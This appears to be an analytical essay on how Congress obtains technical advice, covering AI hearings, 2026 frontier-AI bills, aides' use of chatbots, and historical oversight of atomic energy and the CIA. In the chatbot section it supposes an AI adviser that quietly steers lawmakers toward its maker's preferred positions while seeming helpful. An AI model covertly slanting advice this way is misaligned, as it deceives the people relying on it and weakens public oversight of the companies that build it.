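Since OTA closed, members of Congress have had to get technical advice from hearings, their own staff, party leaders, the remaining support agencies and companies with a stake in their decisions. Political scientists have studied several of these sources. Most of their evidence concerns subjects other than AI, but it helps explain how Congress responded when it took up AI in 2023.

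### Who testifies

A committee's chair chooses most of its witnesses. Since 1970 the minority party has been able to call its own on at least one day of each hearing, so members can hear experts contradict each other, much as jurors do. But the political scientists Pamela Ban, Ju Yeon Park and Hye Young You write in *How Congress Gathers Information* (2025) that legislators pick witnesses who suit their goals.

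*How Are Politicians Informed?* (Ban, Park and You, 2023) covers 74,082 congressional hearings between 1960 and 2018 and sorts their 755,540 witnesses by employer. A quarter worked for federal agencies, about 15% for corporations or trade associations, and about 8% for think tanks or universities. By the end of the period, Congress was hearing about a fifth as many witnesses as in the late 1970s.

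Ban and colleagues wanted to distinguish witnesses who bring analysis from those who bring personal stories. They listed words typical of reasoning and of requests for information, then used House transcripts from 1997 to 2016 to calculate what share of each witness's testimony these words made up. Officials and researchers scored highest, and private citizens and religious representatives lowest. The gap is fairly small, since in testimony of average length, about 1,900 words, an official uses about 32 more of the listed words than a private citizen does. The measure doesn't account for whether a statement is true, so a company scientist who misled a committee in careful technical language would score very well.

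When House committees are exploring a subject without a bill to consider, a larger share of their witnesses are officials, researchers and company representatives. When a hearing concerns a particular bill, committees turn more to unions, trade associations and membership groups, which can tell them who will object. This makes political sense, but it means committees hear less from researchers once there is a text to criticise. Technical mistakes in an AI bill are likely to be in its definitions and thresholds, which don't exist until the bill is drafted.

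When the president and the House majority come from different parties, officials' share of witnesses falls by 2.6 percentage points and researchers' share rises by about 2. Committees avoid officials mainly in hearings on the president's priorities. A committee that distrusts the president may therefore hear less from the government's AI testers when AI is high on the president's agenda.

### Fewer researchers after OTA

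Ban and colleagues found that after OTA closed in 1995, the two House committees that had relied on it heavily cut the share of their witnesses from think tanks and universities by at least 24% relative to other committees, although they might have been expected to invite more outside scientists. The share stayed low in the following Congresses. The two committees, Energy and Commerce and Science, Space and Technology, had requested 55 OTA reports between 1990 and 1995, while the Small Business Committee had requested one. Ban and colleagues compared the change in the two committees' hearings after 1995 with the change in other committees' hearings, so that anything affecting all committees equally would cancel out.

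In absolute terms, the 24% fall amounted to fewer than two witnesses in every hundred, because research witnesses had made up only 7.3% of the total.

A likely reason is that OTA's analysts knew the scientists and helped committees find the right ones and make sense of their disagreements. In 1995 Congress also cut the committee staff who might otherwise have done this work. Every committee lost staff, so the comparison removes some of the effect of those cuts, but not all of it if they did more damage where hearings were more technical. The comparison also cannot separate the effect of OTA's closure from that of other changes at those two committees that year, such as a new chair who preferred different witnesses. Two committees are too few for a firm conclusion. Still, the result fits what committees said about OTA, and it suggests that an in-house adviser makes outside experts more useful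 instead of replacing them.

### Speeches, staff and party leaders

Members of Congress don't always learn from the scientists who testify at hearings. *Scientists in Congress* (Ban, Park and You, 2026) uses transcripts from 1997 to 2018 to separate questions that seek analysis from grandstanding, where a member uses a turn to make a political point. Members of both parties grandstand more when the witness is a researcher, especially one from a think tank, and when the issue is polarised. Republicans do it more than Democrats and ask fewer analytical questions, particularly of university scholars. Members whose constituents have less education also grandstand more towards researchers.

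A member who grandstands may have already learned the substance from staff, so grandstanding is weak evidence of ignorance. But members have less staff time for policy than they used to. Crosson, Furnas, LaPira and Burgat (2021) found that members of both parties had moved resources from legislative work to district activities, which help them win elections. This is probably rational for an individual member, because voters are much more likely to notice a prompt reply to a letter than a failure to read a bill closely.

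According to James Curry's *Legislating in the Dark* (2015), party leaders and committee chairs in the House have the staff and time to master a bill, and most other members rely on what these leaders tell them. Leaders can increase this dependence by releasing a long bill late or changing it shortly before the vote. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, each member has formal authority over her own vote, but the leader often has real authority over it.

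Following a leader works well enough if the leader and the member want the same thing, which a member can usually assume on taxes or abortion. That is harder to assume on AI, because the issue divides both parties. A member who follows her leader on whether states may regulate AI developers could end up taking a position far from the one she would have chosen with more information.

### Does better information change decisions?

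Experiments suggest that, at least on small matters, evidence can change what politicians do rather than only help them defend positions they already hold, so hiring better advisers may be worthwhile. For *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (2018), Adam Zelizer arranged for randomly chosen state legislators to receive staff briefings on pending bills. The briefings made them more likely to cosponsor the bills. In later work, Zelizer found that legislators also took cues from colleagues who had been briefed, so informing a few can influence others.

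*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira, Rao and Santini, 2021) reports experiments across 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. Mayors were willing to pay to learn the results of policy evaluations, and they changed their beliefs after seeing the results. They gave more weight to studies with larger samples, which is a sensible rule for a layperson. In another experiment, the researchers told randomly chosen mayors about evidence that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. This made their towns 10 percentage points more likely to adopt the letters.

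These conditions were favourable, and a senator deciding whether to restrict an AI developer has none of the same advantages. Cosponsoring a bill is easy, and a reminder letter brings in money without making a powerful enemy. The information also came from people with no obvious stake in the outcome.

*Partisan Disparities in the Use of Science in Policy* (2025), by Furnas, LaPira and Wang, traced citations of scientific research in documents from congressional committees and think tanks. Committee documents were about 1.8 times as likely to cite research when Democrats were in control. Left-leaning think tanks were about five times as likely to cite research as right-leaning ones, and the two sides mostly cited different papers. A citation does not show that research changed anyone's mind, since staff can look for a supporting study after the decision. But if the parties read different research,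 a good new study may reach only one of them.

Information can influence politicians, but its source and timing matter a great deal. The best time to brief members of Congress about AI is probably before their parties have taken sides, and in 2023 the parties largely hadn't.

### The Senate's AI hearings

In May 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee began a series of hearings called "Oversight of AI". In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analysed all six hearings, about 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses. Leach grouped short passages by theme and identified three beliefs that industry witnesses put forward and senators took up: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American AI companies serve American values.

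Senators tended to drop the caveats when they repeated witnesses' claims. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the first hearing that AI might one day help with climate change and curing cancer, but that current systems could not. At the second hearing the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, put the cash value of human-level AI at $14 quadrillion or more. He did not explain the figure at the hearing, as Leach points out, though any senator could have asked him to.

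The belief that AI development was inevitable did more harm, because it concerned the senators' own powers. Blumenthal said of proposals to pause AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen." That may have been a good political forecast, but Congress itself decides whether to order a pause. William Dally of the chip maker Nvidia told senators that the genie was out of the bottle, since anyone could obtain AI algorithms. This was a fair point about software that was already public, but it did not mean Congress could do nothing about the next, larger models, whose developers need enormous numbers of chips.

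Leach writes that industry representatives "overwhelmingly" dominated the hearings, but the accompanying witness list classes only eight of the 21 witnesses as purely from the technology industry. Three more had ties to both industry and research, and they included prominent critics of AI companies, such as Gary Marcus. Leach did not count how often each belief came up or check whether senators already held it before the hearings, so the study cannot show that industry testimony persuaded them.

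Leach also treats most claims about AI's future abilities as hype. A senator who had done the same would have been poorly prepared for 2026. By April of that year, Anthropic was restricting access to a model called Mythos because it appeared able to break into the computer systems of banks and government agencies. Lay overseers will make mistakes if they believe everything companies tell them or dismiss all of it.

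Many of the members who attended a House roundtable that month were worried about Mythos, according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), an article on Rep. Dave Min's website. They asked whether federal workers were giving sensitive data to chatbots and whether a model might refuse to help with lethal military action. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether the AI race might be "engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, founder of a technology think tank, replied, "I don't think it's going to kill us." He then said the government should fund safety research because "We need to know a lot more about how the models work."

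Crane asked a good question. It took no technical training to ask it, or to notice that the second part of Atkinson's answer weakens the first. A useful follow-up would have been to ask Atkinson what evidence would change his mind.

### What staff lack, and who offers to supply it

Many elected officials feel they don't know enough about AI. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of surveys of about 500 local officials in 2022 and a similar number in 2023. Only 30% felt well enough informed to make decisions about AI, and 52% did not. Support for regulating AI nevertheless rose from 56% to 74% between the two surveys. These were county and town officials, few of whom expected to make decisions about AI soon, but members of Congress could easily be in a similar position, sure that they should act without knowing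 what to do.

Members' staff have to work out the details. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, told Transformer that congressional aides come to him saying their boss wants "to do something on AI", with no further direction. He thinks technical talent is scarce in Congress, especially among conservatives. Companies offer briefings and spend heavily on lobbying. In 2025 Meta spent $26 million and Google $16.5 million on all issues, including AI, while Anthropic and OpenAI together spent $6 million.

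Company briefings can still be useful. Nvidia's engineers know more about chips than almost anyone in government, and legislators should ask them how chips work. Legislators should be more careful with the engineers' opinion on whether the United States should restrict chip exports, because Nvidia makes money from selling chips. But a briefing usually mixes technical explanation with policy opinion, and an aide with little background may not recognize which is which.

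Fellowships also bring in knowledge. TechCongress places technologists in members' offices, and the Horizon Fellowship places people in Congress and federal agencies. Hammond's foundation trains conservative staff who already work there, and helps run a network for senior policymakers that includes trips to San Francisco to hear from AI companies. These programmes cost Congress little because private donors pay for them, but the main complaint about them is also that they are privately funded.

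Politico reported in 2023 that Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was paying for Horizon fellows in offices that worked on AI policy. Critics objected to the foundation's ties to OpenAI and Anthropic, and said its money would draw attention from present harms to catastrophic risks. Horizon denied pursuing a policy agenda. Later that year Politico reported that Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, IBM and Nvidia had helped fund AI fellows in Senate offices through the American Association for the Advancement of Science.

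Neither report showed that a fellow had changed a bill to please a donor, but such influence would be hard to detect because it could affect which experts a fellow calls or which risks seem worth a hearing. A fellow who hopes for a job at an AI company has a conflict of interest whoever pays the stipend. A member can reduce the problem by asking who pays and by having someone with different backers read the fellow's work. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute thinks the fellowships do more good than harm but asks why Congress relies on the private sector for expertise "when the legislative branch can just hire it itself". Members have the money and the legal power to do so, and it is hard to see a good reason for relying on the private sector instead.

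### What members proposed in 2026

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) released the most detailed proposal for frontier AI, a 269-page draft called the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. Obernolte has a master's degree in artificial intelligence, so he is about as qualified as any member to check technical claims.

The draft would require developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish and follow plans for managing catastrophic risk. They would also have to hire a licensed outside auditor and report serious safety incidents to the Commerce Department within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives were in immediate danger. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office also lists protections for whistleblowers and $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's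 AI testing body. The center would license the auditors and could pay technical experts above normal government rates.

Some of this rests on facts that a layperson can check. Accountants can verify revenue. A court can establish whether a company filed a report within 15 days. The definition of a frontier model looks more technical, since it covers models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, but the sum is easy. Engineers estimate the number of operations in the main training run as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with 1 trillion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens, takes about

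6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^26 operations,

which is just over the line. Halving either number would put it well under. Obernolte and Trahan also count computing used for later improvements to the model. The difficulty is that the figures come from the developer, so somebody has to inspect its records. Whether computing power is a good guide to danger is a separate question, and one that members have to take from experts.

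The draft is weakest where it defines acceptable risk. An auditor would have to judge whether, with the developer's precautions in place, the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose a model is expected to bring $5 billion in benefits but could cause a disaster costing $1 trillion. If the chance of disaster is 0.1%, the expected loss is $1 billion and the model passes. If the chance is 1%, the expected loss is $10 billion and it fails. Nobody can currently estimate such chances well enough to tell these two cases apart.

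The benefits are just as easy to dispute. If a developer persuaded the auditor to credit its model with $14 trillion in benefits, a thousandth of Russell's $14 quadrillion, the model would pass even if the trillion-dollar disaster were certain. The test also weighs profits and cures for some people against the deaths of others, which is a political judgment. Obernolte and Trahan could have set a limit themselves, such as the highest acceptable chance of a mass-casualty accident. It would still be hard to measure whether a model met that limit, but elected officials would have chosen it.

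Fines of up to $1 million a day come to at most $365 million a year. That would be ruinous for a company just over the $500 million threshold, but less than 1% of revenue for one that takes in $50 billion. The richest developers probably also gain the most from releasing a model early, so they would fear the fines least. Attorneys general could ask a court for an injunction, which might worry these companies more.

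A less prominent part of the draft would give members a way to judge predictions they cannot assess in advance. It would require the Labor Department to publish employment forecasts for at least 15 occupations that AI is likely to affect. Each forecast would give a range from the 20th to the 80th percentile, and the department would keep a public archive of the forecasts and their outcomes. If the forecasts are well calibrated, about 60% of the outcomes should fall within their ranges, and a member could count how many did without knowing anything about AI or labour economics.

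The loudest objections were about whether states or the federal government should regulate AI development. The draft would stop states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, but they could still regulate how people use the models. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called this a "generational mistake", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). His group had already run advertisements in Massachusetts to press Trahan on the issue. The law firm ArentFox Schiff reported in *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* (2026) that many observers thought the draft unlikely to pass. Members of Congress are well qualified to settle a dispute over state and federal power, but that doesn't make it easier to win enough votes for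 the draft.

In July, Obernolte, Trahan and other members introduced the core of the draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. It keeps the audits, incident reports and risk assessments, with duties that depend on the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported on 17 September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Maxwell Frost, a Florida Democrat, had said at the April roundtable that he didn't "have faith in this institution" to put sensible rules in place.

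Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar took a very different approach that month with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, a November 2026 article in Reason, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill contradicts the assumption Leach found in the Senate hearings, that nobody can stop the technology.

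Sanders and Casar can support banning superintelligence without knowing whether it is possible. If it is impossible, that part of the ban would do little harm, and if it is possible, they think having it would be worse than not having it. Writing the list of precursor traits takes much more technical knowledge. A list that is too broad will cover useful systems that already exist, as the article's title alleges, and developers can work around one that is too narrow. The proposed department would need experts to apply the list, and would face the usual problem of finding some who do not depend on the industry.

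The 2026 bills are generally soundest where they require developers to disclose information, keep their promises or admit inspectors, and weaker where the legal outcome depends on a measurement that scientists cannot yet make.

### Chatbots as advisers

Members and their staff now ask AI models many of their questions. The Washington Post interviewed more than two dozen lawmakers and aides for *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight*, an article that appeared in The Philadelphia Inquirer. The House bought 6,000 licences for Microsoft's Copilot in 2025, and people were using about half of them by the following summer. Both chambers also permit ChatGPT and Gemini, and the House permits Claude. Aides use these tools for speeches, letters from constituents and draft amendments. One aide said his subcommittee had used AI to suggest witnesses for a hearing and questions to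 ask them. Committees once got this kind of help from OTA's analysts.

House guidance forbids staff to give constituents' personal information to a chatbot or to let one finalise legislation. Most of the aides did not know the rules, and nobody could name anyone either chamber had punished for breaking them. In June an aide to Representative Anna Paulina Luna of Florida pasted a chatbot's answer into the public summary of a defence amendment, including the words "Claude responded". This was embarrassing but probably harmless. It would be much harder to notice a mistake in a fluent answer that had no such label.

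Over two years, the Congressional Research Service tested six AI models on one of the service's own jobs, summarising bills. The models summarised about 1,000 bills, and fewer than 3% of the summaries met the service's standards for accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity. Its director, Karen Donfried, gave these figures to a House committee in June 2026, according to FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI* (2026). At the same hearing, Representative Greg Murphy asked an AI whether it should replace the service, and it answered that it probably should not.

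The result is a poor guide to what the best models can do now, because some of the models were probably out of date before the two years of tests ended. A summary that fails a strict standard can also still be a useful first draft, and Donfried gave no comparable figure for first drafts by people. She was asking for $1.6 million a year for specialised models and staff to run them, which gave her a reason to stress the failures. The service plans to test five more tools in fiscal 2027, including ChatGPT and Claude. The tests so far do show that offices take a risk when they trust summaries they haven't checked. Most offices have no equivalent of the service's reviewers, so they would not know whether their own tools were doing any better.

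In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) argues for using AI anyway. When courts and legislatures struggle to follow what government experts are doing, they have usually demanded more records and reasons, which eventually become unreadable themselves. The Environmental Protection Agency took three years, dealt with 700,000 comments and wrote a 200-page explanation to change a single number in its limit on fine particles in the air. Caputo argues that AI could translate such material, pick out the assumptions that matter and let overseers question a huge record with little effort. Congress could then check the substance of a decision instead of only confirming that the paperwork exists.

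The same tools could help an aide with a developer's safety report. She could ask which dangers the company did not test for, or whether a claim in the summary matches the results at the back. By making reports easier to read, the tools make disclosure rules more valuable, but they do not replace those rules because no tool can find a test result that the company left out.

The main objection is that the AI adviser is made by the companies Congress is trying to oversee. In the Aghion and Tirole example from earlier, the principal was informed 10% of the time and her expected return was 46. If an honest AI adviser raised that 10% to 50%, and nothing else changed, her return would rise to 70. But if the adviser quietly steered her towards whatever its maker prefers, which is worth half as much to her, she would feel much better informed while her return fell to 45, slightly less than she had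 without any help.

Copilot is designed not to criticise parties or politicians, and a company could also shape its chatbot's answers about its own regulation in ways that are harder to see. The slant could be unintentional, since a model may acquire its maker's views during training. The Inquirer article gives no evidence that chatbots favour their makers when advising on AI policy.

Staff could put the same question to models from rival companies and look into any disagreement. They could also test a model on disputes where the answer is known and unfavorable to the company that made it. These checks should catch a bias specific to one company. They would be less effective on subjects such as legal liability, where developers have similar interests and their models might share a bias. There, an office still needs someone who knows enough to doubt the answer and isn't hoping to work for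 the company whose model gave it.

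## Committees whose members became specialists: atomic energy and intelligence

Legislators would depend less on lobbyists and chatbots if they had time to learn a subject well. The 18 members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had that time from 1946 to 1977. They learned far more about a new technology than legislators usually do, and they used what they knew mostly to promote it. The committees that oversee American intelligence agencies have the same legal right to information, but few of their members have served long enough to become experts.

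### The best-informed committee in Congress

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put a commission of five civilians, the Atomic Energy Commission, in charge of nuclear weapons and nuclear power. Much of the work was secret, and some members of Congress were uneasy about giving five people so much control. So the act also created a joint committee of nine senators and nine representatives to oversee the commission.

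*9/11 Commission Recommendations*, a 2004 Congressional Research Service report on whether to copy the joint committee, describes its powers. The Atomic Energy Commission had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", so members heard about plans while they could still change them. In 1954 Congress extended this duty to the Defense Department's atomic work. All bills on atomic energy went to the joint committee, and its members negotiated the compromise when the House and Senate passed different versions. From 1951 the Atomic Energy Commission also had to wait 30 days before sharing secret data with another country, which gave Congress time to object.

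The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had about 20 staff when the law limited most committees to four professionals and six clerks. Its members faced no term limits and did not have to give up a seat on another committee to join, so few left. Chet Holifield and Melvin Price joined in 1946 and were both still members when Holifield became chairman in 1961.

Other legislators knew far less. Senator Stuart Symington of Missouri had spent 18 years on the Armed Services Committee without learning how many atomic weapons the military had or where it kept them. He found out only after he joined the joint committee in 1971.

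The committee's members were willing to fight for information. Lewis Strauss, who became chairman of the commission in 1953, withheld some information from them on the grounds that he was also President Eisenhower's confidential adviser. Senator Clinton Anderson of New Mexico led a long campaign against him, and in 1958 Strauss declined another term. The committee confirmed his successor, John McCone, only after he assured members that he shared their view of how to run the commission.

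### How the overseers became promoters

In a 1961 study of the committee, Harold Green and Allen Rosenthal called the commission "willing but cautious" and found that from late 1949 the committee pushed it to expand. One observer credited the committee with the decision to develop the hydrogen bomb, which the commission's scientific advisers had opposed, and with saving the first nuclear submarine from hostile admirals. Members disregarded the president's budget when it left out a project they wanted.

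The committee's members were often keener on nuclear power than the commission they oversaw. This differs from the usual kind of capture, in which the people being overseen win over the overseer. The Congressional Research Service gives several clues to the reason. Members shared a belief in nuclear power, and people without it were probably less willing to spend decades on the subject. Members were also close to those who built the technology. Symington was shocked at the influence of Vice Admiral Hyman Rickover, whose nuclear ships and submarines cost billions of dollars. And because members took part in the commission's decisions, criticising those decisions later would have meant criticising themselves. Craig Hosmer, a California Republican on the committee, complained in 1960 that nobody clearly understood which matters the committee decided and which the commission did.

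The joint committee itself acted for more than 500 other members of Congress, who had no good way to check it. These members received one bill, with little information about the alternatives, and nearly always passed it. This was reasonable while most of Congress also wanted more nuclear technology. By the early 1970s, however, many members were worried about reactor accidents, radioactive waste and the spread of weapons. A 1974 White House paper held by the Ford Library noted that many members felt poorly informed on nuclear matters. Symington had introduced a bill that July to get the Senate the information it needed.

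Critics also objected that the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Congress abolished the commission in 1974 and gave the two jobs to separate agencies. The joint committee had the same conflict, and in 1976 the advocacy group Common Cause called it a "huckster for the nuclear power industry". House Democrats stripped the committee of power in January 1977, and Congress formally abolished it that August.

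The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 suggested the committee as a model for overseeing intelligence. Green and Rosenthal thought that under ordinary committees the country would have invested substantially less in atomic energy and fallen well short of the technology it had by 1961. This is a good defence if the committee's job was to deliver what Congress wanted during the early Cold War. But Green and Rosenthal measured success by how much nuclear technology the country built, and they wrote before the main disputes over reactor safety.

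The committee was very good at stopping officials from hiding things or moving slowly, but poor at asking whether they should slow down. It had knowledge, access and strong motivation, but it was not independent of the programme's goals. A committee on frontier AI could develop the same weakness if its members were mostly enthusiasts and developers' secrets stayed within the committee.

### The same rights without the expertise

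Congress set up permanent intelligence committees in the 1970s, after investigations led by Senator Frank Church and Representative Otis Pike exposed possible abuses by the intelligence agencies. It gave both committees the right to be "fully and currently informed", the same wording as in the 1946 act, but not the atomic committee's other advantages.

In *Eyes on Spies* (2011), the political scientist Amy Zegart argues that Congress has limited its own ability to oversee intelligence agencies. Her essay *The Roots of Weak Congressional Intelligence Oversight* gives much of the evidence. Only two of the 535 members of the 2009–10 Congress had ever worked for an intelligence agency, whereas at least a third of armed services committee members have typically served in the military. Bob Graham, a former chairman of the Senate intelligence committee, said that members usually needed half of their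 eight-year term on the committee to learn the basics.

The House limited its intelligence committee members to four two-year terms, and the Senate also had a limit until 2005. Between 1975 and 2008, 15% of the Senate committee's members served for ten years or more, compared with 30% on Armed Services. In the House, the figures were 5% and 32%. These gaps mostly reflect the limits, since a member who must leave after eight years can't normally serve for ten. But most members of the House committee stayed for four years or less, leaving well before the limit. Some lost elections or retired, but many probably didn't want to stay.

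Members of the intelligence committees cannot tell voters much about their secret work, and few voters ask. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, pointed out that a seat on the committee never brings a member's district a new road or bridge. In 1987, 73% of the Senate committee's members also held top leadership posts in the chamber, but by 2007 only 33% did.

Supporters of term limits say the limits stop agencies from winning committee members over. Zegart doubts this was the real reason for them, because Congress never imposed such limits on the armed services committees. She thinks the limits survived because they let members move to committees that win them more votes. She may be right about the motive, but the atomic committee shows that the worry about agencies winning members over was reasonable.

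The limits also did little to prevent capture, because members who know little rely on their staff, and many of the staff came from the agencies. McClatchy counted more than 40 committee staff members with a CIA background. Mieke Eoyang of the think tank Third Way, interviewed for the same investigation in *Spooks on the Hill*, worried about staff who later returned to an agency. But she also said that officials would answer a question only if a member asked it precisely, and a former CIA officer is more likely to know how to phrase it.

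Congress also did not make up for members' inexperience by hiring more staff. The Senate committee's full-time staff fell from 40 in 1977 to 34 in 2007, while the Armed Services Committee's staff grew by 59%. The Government Accountability Office could not audit the CIA, at the intelligence agencies' insistence. Members had to read classified papers in a secure room, and one staffer estimated that fewer than half of them did.

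The committees also had little control over money. They could approve or reject a programme, but separate appropriations committees decided whether to pay for it. The Senate intelligence committee voted twice to kill a satellite programme that had reportedly risen in cost from $5 billion to $9.5 billion and could take photographs only in daylight and clear weather, but the appropriators kept funding it. Kit Bond, then the intelligence committee's vice chairman, said the appropriators usually got through the entire intelligence bill in about 20 minutes. After 2001 the Senate voted 73 to 24 against giving its intelligence committee control of the money. The only appropriator who voted in favour also sat on the intelligence committee.

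In the satellite case, the committee understood the problem but lacked the power to act. More often, its members knew too little to use their right to information, and voters gave them no reason to learn more.

### Testing the CIA's claims about interrogation

In 2002 the CIA began holding suspected terrorists in secret prisons and using what it called "enhanced interrogation techniques", including waterboarding and days without sleep. At first it briefed only the chairman and vice chairman of each intelligence committee. Graham asked questions that September, and the CIA avoided answering until he left the committee at the end of the year. The full Senate committee learned of the techniques on 6 September 2006, the day President George W. Bush announced the programme to the public.

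Senator Dianne Feinstein, who became chairman in 2009, described how the committee came to investigate the CIA's treatment of detainees in a speech published by Bennett (2014), in *Senator Feinstein to Speak on the Senate Floor Regarding the SSCI Report*. In December 2007 the New York Times reported that the CIA had destroyed videotapes of two detainees' interrogations. Hayden, then the CIA's director, said the committee could have had the tapes if it had asked, but the committee had not known they existed. He offered the CIA's written cables instead. Staff who read them found much harsher treatment than Hayden had described, and in March 2009 the committee voted 14–1 to investigate.

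A small team led by Daniel Jones did most of the work on the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Committee Study of the Central Intelligence Agency's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014). In her foreword, Feinstein writes that the CIA made the team read its documents in a building the agency leased. The team spent more than three years reviewing over six million pages. Internal emails were particularly useful. The Federation of American Scientists' *CIA Torture Report* points out that emails mentioned the waterboarding of one detainee, Abu Zubaydah, that the official cables left out.

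The CIA had told presidents, Congress and the Justice Department that the techniques produced "otherwise unavailable" intelligence, which had stopped attacks or led to captures. For its main test, the team traced the source of the important information in 20 of the successes the CIA had cited. A claim failed if the government had the information from another source, if the detainee's statements played no part in the success, or if the plot was not a real threat. Feinstein reported that all 20 claims failed.

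The CIA had chosen both the examples and the standard, so it could hardly complain that staff had picked its weakest cases. The team needed the documents, enough background to follow them, and years to put events in order, but it did not need to know how to conduct an interrogation.

They also found that the CIA repeatedly gave Congress inaccurate information, and that at least 26 of the 119 known detainees did not meet the CIA's own standard for detention. The CIA paid more than $80 million to two psychologists and their company, and the psychologists both designed the techniques and judged how well they worked, a conflict of interest that a layperson can recognize.

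### The dispute over the findings

The committee approved the study in December 2012 by 9 votes to 6, with one Republican in favour. In its reply, the CIA (2013) agreed that it had been unprepared, had detained some people under a flawed reading of its authority and had never properly analysed whether the techniques worked. It denied deliberately misleading Congress and insisted that the programme had produced unique intelligence that saved lives. It blamed the study's errors on the lack of interviews and the staff's unfamiliarity with how the agency uses intelligence.

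However, the CIA took no position on whether it could have obtained the same intelligence without the techniques, and called the answer "unknowable". This was a large retreat from its earlier defence of the programme, when it had said that the intelligence was otherwise unavailable. The committee's staff seem to have been right to dispute that claim, even if some detainees did say useful things after harsh treatment.

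Six Republicans on the committee wrote that the programme had "saved lives and played a vital role in weakening Al Qaeda", Fox News reported. Their party had withdrawn from the investigation in 2009, when the attorney general widened a criminal inquiry into the interrogations. Because of that inquiry, the CIA also would not instruct its employees to give interviews, so committee staff used earlier interviews by the agency's inspector general and historians. The Republicans critiqued the study but did not conduct a separate investigation. A second team with the same documents would have helped lay readers much more, by showing them where the two teams disagreed and why.

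Zegart also criticized the study, and Feinstein (2015) answers her objections in *A Reply to Amy Zegart on the SSCI Study*. Zegart thought the study took too long, lacked bipartisan support and left the public unable to check most of the evidence, since the committee published only a 499-page summary of more than 6,700 pages. She gave the example of the courier who led the CIA to Osama bin Laden. The committee's staff counted the first mention of him as the tip-off, and it came from sources the CIA had not treated harshly. The CIA's defenders said that nobody grasped his importance until harsh interrogations produced more information. Feinstein replied that the earlier information was extensive, and she blamed the CIA for most of the delay. The agency took more than three years to hand over all the documents, and in 2014 it searched computers set aside for the committee's staff.

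The study came too late to protect any detainee. The CIA last used the techniques in December 2007, according to *Statement from Director Brennan on the SSCI Study* (Brennan, 2014), and President Barack Obama banned them in January 2009, before the investigation formally began. A later president could have reversed that ban without Congress, but in June 2015 the Senate voted 78–21 to limit interrogators to methods in the Army Field Manual, and the limit became law. Feinstein credits the study for this change. It probably helped, though many senators already opposed the techniques. The CIA also adopted eight internal recommendations, but it admitted that it had fallen short in holding individuals accountable, and officials who expect no penalty have little reason to fear an investigation, however thorough.

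### Secrecy and the missing outsiders

Most committees get help from journalists, think tanks and pressure groups. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* explains that intelligence committees lack much of this help because outsiders can't see the work. The atomic committee had the same problem in its early years. Opposition grew once companies were building reactors near towns, where people could ask about accidents and waste. In the CIA case, a newspaper report about destroyed tapes prompted senators to investigate a programme they had not uncovered through their legal right to information.

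AI models that developers use only internally are similarly hard for outsiders to see. A specialist AI committee could demand documents about them, but it would have to know what to ask for. It would probably ask harder questions if some of its members doubted that the models should be built at all.

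## Scientists as advisers to heads of government

Presidents and prime ministers can usually get secret information more easily than legislators can, because the officials who hold it work for them. Few leaders can judge technical information without help, so many have had scientists advise them. How well this works depends a lot on whether the leader hears from more than one scientist.

### Churchill's adviser and the bombing of German cities

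Frederick Lindemann, an Oxford physicist who became Lord Cherwell, was Winston Churchill's friend and closest scientific adviser. He was valuable partly as a check on the armed services. In 1941 he had a civil servant, David Bensusan-Butt, compare bomber crews' reports with photographs from their raids. Only about a third of the aircraft whose crews reported attacking a target had come within five miles of it. Senior air force commanders disputed the statistics, and the Air Ministry would probably not have given them to Churchill.

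On 30 March 1942 Cherwell sent Churchill a short argument for bombing German housing. He estimated from British experience that a ton of bombs made 100 to 200 people homeless, and that each new bomber would drop about 40 tons in its lifetime. Britain expected to build 10,000 bombers by the middle of 1943. If half their bombs fell on the built-up areas of Germany's 58 largest towns, most of the 22 million inhabitants would lose their homes, and he had little doubt that this would break their spirit.

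Henry Tizard, a chemist who had led the committee behind Britain's radar defences, checked Cherwell's figures. Factories usually delivered about 85% of the planned aircraft, so he expected 7,000 bombers. Cherwell had also assumed that each bomber would fly 14 missions on average, which meant that Britain would lose nearly all of them and end with a force no larger than it started with. Tizard thought it unsafe to count on more than a quarter of the bombs hitting towns, because the new navigation aid had a limited range and the Germans would soon learn to jam it.

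| | Cherwell | Tizard |
|---|---|---|
| Bombers built by mid-1943 | 10,000 | 7,000 |
| Tons of bombs dropped | 400,000 | 200,000 |
| Share landing on towns | 50% | 25% |
| Tons landing on towns | 200,000 | 50,000 |
| People homeless, at 100 to 200 a ton | 20 to 40 million | 5 to 10 million |

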